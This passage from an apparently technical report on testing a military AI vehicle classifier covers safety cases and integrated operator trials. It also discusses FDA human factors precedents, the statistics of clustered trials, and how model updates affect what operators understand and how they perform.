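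Confirmation bias is harder to deal with. People whose job is to argue that a system is acceptable tend to look for evidence that it is, and Leveson has criticised safety cases for this. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a case can turn into a paperwork exercise, as a review found after a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The review described a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway". A programme can reduce the bias by deciding in advance which results would refute each claim and by paying outside reviewers to find defeaters. But critics are right that there is little robust evidence that safety cases improve safety, and joining several evaluations in one case does not remove that doubt.

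Sharing evidence can also make the evaluators less independent. If the programme office picks the crew and the scenarios for everyone, an ethical evaluator who uses the results has no separate check on them. The teams should therefore share the raw records but draw their own conclusions, and any team should be able to demand another test. How much independence they need depends on the stakes. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's code of practice on safety and security makes it proportionate to the potential harm, according to Vankeirsbilck's summary in *Co assuring Security and Safety during software Development*.

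The last objection is that one weak module can undermine every claim that depends on it. Suppose each study of the operators has a 10 per cent chance of being seriously wrong. With four independent studies, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one is wrong, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance that all four are. With one shared study, both figures are 10 per cent. Sharing a study therefore lowers the chance that the case contains a serious error about operators, but greatly raises the chance that such an error affects every claim.

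In practice, four studies would rarely be independent, since they might all use the same "golden" crew, so sharing one module loses less protection than these figures suggest. A programme could also improve the study by spending part of the money saved on a second trial of the module, run by a different team with different operators, and reserve that trial for claims where a mistake could kill someone.

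## Collecting operator evidence once and keeping it valid after updates

A shared operator module depends on a test event whose records all four teams accept. For the vehicle classifier, a suitable event might involve 12 ordinary crews, each seeing 400 vehicles during realistic shifts. At the classifier's usual error rate of 5 per cent, each crew would see about 20 wrong labels, giving testers about 240 chances to observe whether operators correct a wrong label.

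### Designing one event for four teams

Each team contributes the situations its claim depends on. Safety engineers might ask for the classifier's real errors on vehicles that are hard to classify, suitability testers for dusk and the end of a night shift, and ethical evaluators for civilian vehicles from both provinces. If some of these don't fit the schedule, the team that needs them should find out beforehand that its claim will go untested.

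The teams also need common definitions. Suppose an operator rejects a wrong label after 25 seconds, but the unit acts on labels after 20 seconds. A suitability tester might count this as a caught error, but a safety engineer could not. If testers record the time of every action instead of "caught" or "missed", each team can apply its own limit to the same log.

The most useful records link what an operator did to what that same operator believed and how the mission turned out. This example record is invented.

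| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Person | Crew 7, operator B |
| Versions | Classifier 3.2, display 1.4, March course |
| Conditions | Dusk, two feeds, fifth hour of the shift |
| Label and truth | Personnel carrier, actually a school bus |
| Behaviour | Accepted after 2.1 seconds without enlarging the picture |
| Answer after the last run | Believes the classifier can answer "I don't know" |
| Mission result | The unit asked to fire, and the range controller stopped it |

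A safety engineer would count this as an uncaught error. A suitability tester would identify the operator's false belief as a likely cause, and an ethical evaluator would note that the operator approved a target without looking at it closely.

If testers don't link the log to the questionnaires, they may learn that operators missed 60 of the 240 wrong labels and that six of the 24 operators hold the false belief, but not whether those six made most of the misses. A better course might solve the problem if they did, but the crews may need more time if everyone missed about the same number. DoD Instruction 5000.98 requires a unique identifier for each platform or individual in the test data, which lets testers match each operator's log entries to their questionnaire. Testers can use codes instead of names, and should not show commanders individual scores, so that operators don't behave more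 carefully than they would in service.

### Integrated testing and the decision support key

US defence testers call this kind of shared event integrated testing. Contractors, developmental testers and operational testers plan it together, and each group uses the data for its own evaluation. Under DoD Instruction 5000.98, the planning group includes system users, safety officers, cyber experts and HSI analysts. The instruction doesn't list ethics specialists, but it allows other experts.

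The group's main planning tool is the Integrated Decision Support Key, which links each programme decision to the measures that will inform it and the events that will supply the data. DoD's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), also known as Manual 5000.100, requires every test strategy to include one. Here are a few invented rows for the classifier.

| Decision | Measure | Source of the data |
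|---|---|---|
| Start operational testing | Share of operators who correctly predict the label for an unfamiliar vehicle | Integrated event |
| Give the classifier to units | Share of wrong labels that ordinary crews correct within 20 seconds | Integrated event and a separate operational test |
| Release the next version | The same share with the new version | Follow-on test |

The manual also requires suitability measures for workload, usability, situational awareness, trust and "capacity for responsible use". This requirement partly makes up for the missing item on operator strain in Manual 5000.101 and gives ethical evaluators a reason to ask for a row in the key. But each team still has to list its own assumptions about the operator, or the key won't include them.

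Operational testers must agree in advance on a formal process for deciding which data from an integrated event are good enough for their own evaluation. DoD Manual 5000.100 also requires a risk assessment to determine how much independent testing a decision needs and how much it can rely on earlier results. The factors it suggests include how closely users were involved, how realistic the earlier tests were and how much harm a failure could do.

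### Medical devices as a precedent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long expected makers of medical devices to base their user tests on the harm a mistake could cause. The manufacturer lists every user task in a use-related risk analysis and identifies the critical ones, broadly those where a mistake could cause serious harm. Representative users perform the critical tasks with the final design in a human factors validation test. When somebody makes a mistake, testers find out why and whether the design contributed. Programming the dose is a critical task for an infusion pump, and checking the picture behind a label would be one for the vehicle classifier.

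A test customarily includes at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. A test of this size is good at finding common flaws but can't show that a serious mistake is rare. If a design flaw affects one user in five, the chance that at least one of 15 people will encounter it is 96 per cent. If it affects one in 20, the chance is only 54 per cent. Even if none of the 15 makes a mistake, the true failure rate could be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

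The main guidance is FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), which the agency revised in August for the first time since 2016. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision does not fundamentally change what the agency expects of validation tests, so these tests probably still need the usual number of participants.

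A second document took effect on 1 August and covers what manufacturers should send to the FDA. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that it had not always been clear which devices needed test results in the application. FDA officials described three categories in a July briefing, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026).

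| Category | Example from the briefing | What the manufacturer should submit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software that detects lesions in the gut gets a better algorithm, with the same interface | A conclusion and a short summary |
| 2 | An implanted infusion pump gets a larger reservoir | The reasons why no new test results are needed |
| 3 | The pump's programming screen becomes a colour touchscreen with new menus | A full report, including a new validation study |

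The first example is the most relevant to AI. A change belongs in category 1 if the interface, users, uses, environment, training and labelling stay the same. A new algorithm could meet all these conditions and still miss lesions that the old one found. Doctors who had learned where the old software was reliable might then look less carefully in the places where the new one misses lesions. The officials confirmed that the category affects only what the manufacturer submits. Manufacturers must still validate design changes, but neither 2026 document is specifically about AI, and a manufacturer could take the example to mean that a better algorithm needs no new test with doctors.

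Since the end of 2022, US law has also let the FDA authorise some future changes in advance, under a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer that intends to retrain its model could use the plan to specify which new errors would require a test with users.

### Why 240 trials may count as 50

If each wrong label in the classifier event counts as one trial, the 12 crews produce 240 trials. These provide less information than one trial from each of 240 different crews, because results from the same crew tend to be similar. A crew with an observant operator will succeed repeatedly, and one with a false belief about the classifier may fail repeatedly.

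Statisticians describe this resemblance with a within-crew correlation, *r*. It is 0 if one result from a crew says nothing about the others, and 1 if every trial with the same crew has the same result. With *n* trials in total and *m* per crew:

effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

If r is 0.2, the effective sample is 240 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or 50. If the crews corrected 80 per cent of the wrong labels, the 95 per cent confidence interval would then run from about 69 to 91 per cent, compared with about 75 to 85 per cent for 240 independent trials. Adjusting for having only 12 crews would widen it slightly more. Because the lower limit is below 70 per cent, the result just fails to support the module's guarantee of 70 per cent.

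More crews help much more than more trials with the same crews.

| Crews | Trials per crew | Total trials | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 50 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 58 |
| 24 | 10 | 240 | 86 |
| 24 | 20 | 480 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.2, 12 crews can't provide an effective sample of more than 60, however long the event lasts. That correlation is an assumption, so testers should estimate it in a pilot. The 240 trials would be equivalent to about 123 independent trials at a correlation of 0.05, but only 23 at 0.5. Research needs the same caution. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of how experience with an AI changes what people expect from it, has 7,200 trials from 240 people, which would be equivalent to about 1,060 independent trials if the correlation within each person were 0.2.

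The loss matters most for rare errors. If crews made no dangerous mistakes in 240 independent trials, testers could say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below about 1.2 per cent. With an effective sample of 50, they could say only that it was below 5.8 per cent. To show a rate below 1 per cent, they would need 299 independent trials. They would need about 72 crews doing 20 trials each to get the equivalent.

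Even this may be optimistic if a few crews are responsible for most of the danger. Suppose one crew in 20 has a false belief that makes it miss every error of a certain kind. A sample of 12 crews has a 54 per cent chance of including no such crew, in which case extra trials with the same 12 would not reveal the problem. Testers can look for the false belief with less effort by asking many more operators what they believe. For mistakes too rare to count, the programme needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the operator.

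### Tests to keep separate

Results from an integrated event can reduce operational testing but can't replace it. DoD Instruction 5000.98 requires dedicated operational tests, in which the contractor's staff may take part only as far as they would help to run or maintain the system in real missions. Without that limit, an engineer standing behind the operators could explain a strange label that a unit in the field would have to interpret by itself. The programme should also reserve some crews who have not seen the scenarios.

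A surprise cyber attack should be kept off the schedule that every team reads. A small group can plan it, with someone at the range who knows enough to stop it if it becomes dangerous. It should come last for any crew that takes part in other tests, because operators who have just discovered false labels will probably trust the classifier less and report a higher workload. Security testers can still use the shared scenarios, crew records and definitions.

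Some measurements also interfere with each other. Freezing the simulation to ask about situational awareness gives operators a rest and may draw their attention to a vehicle they had missed. Asking how sure they are about a label encourages them to check it. Testers can measure this effect by asking questions in only some runs. If crews correct 80 per cent of wrong labels when questioned and 65 per cent when not, 65 per cent is the better estimate of the correction rate in service.

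Testers should also finish all the runs and record the operator's behaviour before asking, "Can the classifier decline to answer?" An operator who hears that question may begin to doubt that it can.

### When a more accurate model makes people worse

The event's results apply to the version of the classifier that the crews used. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook warns that rapid changes to AI systems make it harder to generalise from particular tests. An update can also undermine what operators have learned, even if it makes the AI more accurate.

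Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could also have the answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Accepting all the advice would earn nothing on average, so workers could expect to make money only by learning when the AI was wrong, for example on blue squares.

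Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85 per cent. If the update introduced no new kinds of error, people and the AI did better together. If it introduced new kinds, their joint performance fell below its level with the old AI, because workers had to relearn the AI's weaknesses. The researchers made the labels random so that nobody could become good at the task itself, whereas an experienced vehicle spotter would have more skill of their own to rely on.

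Bansal and colleagues also propose a compatibility score for updates:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Ordinary retraining can produce low compatibility scores. In one test, a model that predicted deaths in hospital improved overall when trained on 5,000 examples instead of 200, but its compatibility score was only 0.40. Developers can add a penalty for new errors during training. Up to a point, this made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy.

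An update can cause problems even when its compatibility score is high. Suppose the old version of the vehicle classifier makes 500 errors in 10,000 labels and the new version makes 300, 100 of them new. The new version is still correct on 9,400 of the 9,500 labels that the old version got right, so compatibility is 99 per cent.

| Version | Familiar errors | New errors | Operators miss | Errors that get through |
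|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 500 | 0 | 20% | 100 |
| New | 200 | 100 | 20% of familiar errors, 90% of new ones | 40 + 90 = 130 |

The classifier makes 40 per cent fewer errors, but 30 per cent more errors get past the operators. A test of the classifier alone would show only the improvement.

### What operators notice about an update

Operators may not notice that a model has changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs with a facial recognition system. The system switched at random between two models over eight searches. In 49 per cent of cases, people judged correctly whether the model had changed, which is about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57 per cent of cases when the model had changed and in 62 per cent when it hadn't.

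The newer model found 76 per cent of the correct matches in a benchmark, against 54 per cent for the older one. With the newer model, people recognised 63 per cent of the correct matches on their screens, up from 56 per cent, and were no less likely to pick a wrong face. The figures for people probably understate the newer model's benefit, because they leave out matches that the older model never displayed. But they show that people did not become much better at judging the faces they were shown.

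Telling people about an update doesn't ensure they understand it. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users that a new model was available and let them switch between it and the old model for two weeks. The users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. They also developed conflicting theories about how the models worked. For example, one user thought the old model focused on the soldiers' caps.

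Examples can help if developers choose them well. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) analysed the choices of 280 people who corrected a software agent in a simple game and then saw an updated version. One group compared the versions on the game board where they had given their corrections, and another on a board where the versions differed most. When an update made the agent worse overall, the first group chose the better version 42 per cent of the time and the second group 73 per cent. But the two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so asking operators whether they liked a briefing is a poor way to judge how well it informed them.

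A briefing on a new classifier should therefore show operators vehicles that the old and new versions label differently, especially those that only the new version gets wrong. Testers should then check whether the briefing worked. *The Belief Update Gate* points out that people who have seen an AI perform well may carry high expectations into a quite different task. Trust in an old version could carry over to a new one in the same way.

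### Monitoring assumptions about people

A safety case can also go out of date when units change how they use the system, even if the system isn't updated. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) proposes tracking this with "operational claim points", which mark each place where the design argument depends on what happens in service. Each point leads to a separate argument, with evidence that the people who run the system keep up to date.

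One example is an insulin pump that is safe for "routine use". Evidence that people use it this way comes from written procedures and audits in hospital, and from training and regular follow-up at home, such as a check every three months for children. If the follow-up stops, the claim point shows which part of the safety argument is no longer supported.

Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, focus on assumptions about how people interact with the system. Assessors use two diagrams, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, to examine how the design helps people anticipate and control the system in various scenarios. They record the context in which each assumption holds. They repeat the process whenever the safety case is due for an update, and between updates to look for signs that it needs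 revision.

The two approaches complement each other because the diagrams can identify an assumption and a claim point can link it to evidence from service. For the classifier's operator module, a programme might monitor the following.

| Assumption | What to record in service | What should prompt a review |
|---|---|---|
| Operators have 20 seconds for each label | Time between label and action | A commander shortens the limit, or crews routinely act sooner |
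| Nobody watches more than two feeds | Feeds open at each console | Any shift with three or more |
| Operators know that the classifier always guesses | Answers from 20 operators every three months | More than one wrong answer |
| The classifier's errors resemble those in the test event | A sample of labels that a second person checks | A new kind of error |

The data in the last row takes the most work to collect, because the log doesn't show which accepted labels were wrong and someone has to check them. If that person checks 200 labels a week and 5 per cent are wrong, it takes ten weeks to collect 100 errors. Monitoring can therefore catch gradual changes, but it is too slow to be the first test of a major update.

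### When an update needs new tests with people

DoD Instruction 5000.98 requires programme managers to work with testers on criteria for re-evaluating a system in service, such as the passage of time or a change of mission. It calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of AI-enabled systems. Testers must also check whether data they have already accepted are still valid when hardware or software changes. The instruction leaves the thresholds to each programme.

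| Change | Test with people before release |
|---|---|
| A security patch that leaves the labels, scores and speed the same | None |
| Fewer errors, with no new kinds | Brief the operators and question a sample of them |
| New kinds of error, or scores with a different meaning | Repeat the trials, mostly with the cases that changed |
| A new screen, alert, time limit or number of feeds | Repeat the trials and measure workload |
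| New users, a new task or more authority for the machine | Repeat the whole event and review the safety and ethical arguments |

The third rule could delay an update that would improve safety, so the programme can make an exception if fewer errors would get through than before even if operators caught none of the new ones. In the example with 100 new errors, 140 would get through (40 + 100), compared with 100 for the old version, so crews should test the update first. With 50 new errors, the total would be 90, and the update could go out with a briefing. This calculation assumes that the new errors are no more dangerous than the old ones and that operators stay just as alert when errors become rarer. A margin of ten errors may be too small to rely on.

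Errors from small updates can also add up. If ten releases in a row each have a compatibility score of 99 per cent, the tenth could get wrong almost 10 per cent of the cases the original version got right, although no single release looked risky. Developers should therefore compare each version with the last one that crews tested, rather than the previous release.

Urgent security fixes can't always wait for 12 crews to test them. If a fix changes the labels, the programme could release it immediately but forbid units from firing based on a label until crews have tested the new version.
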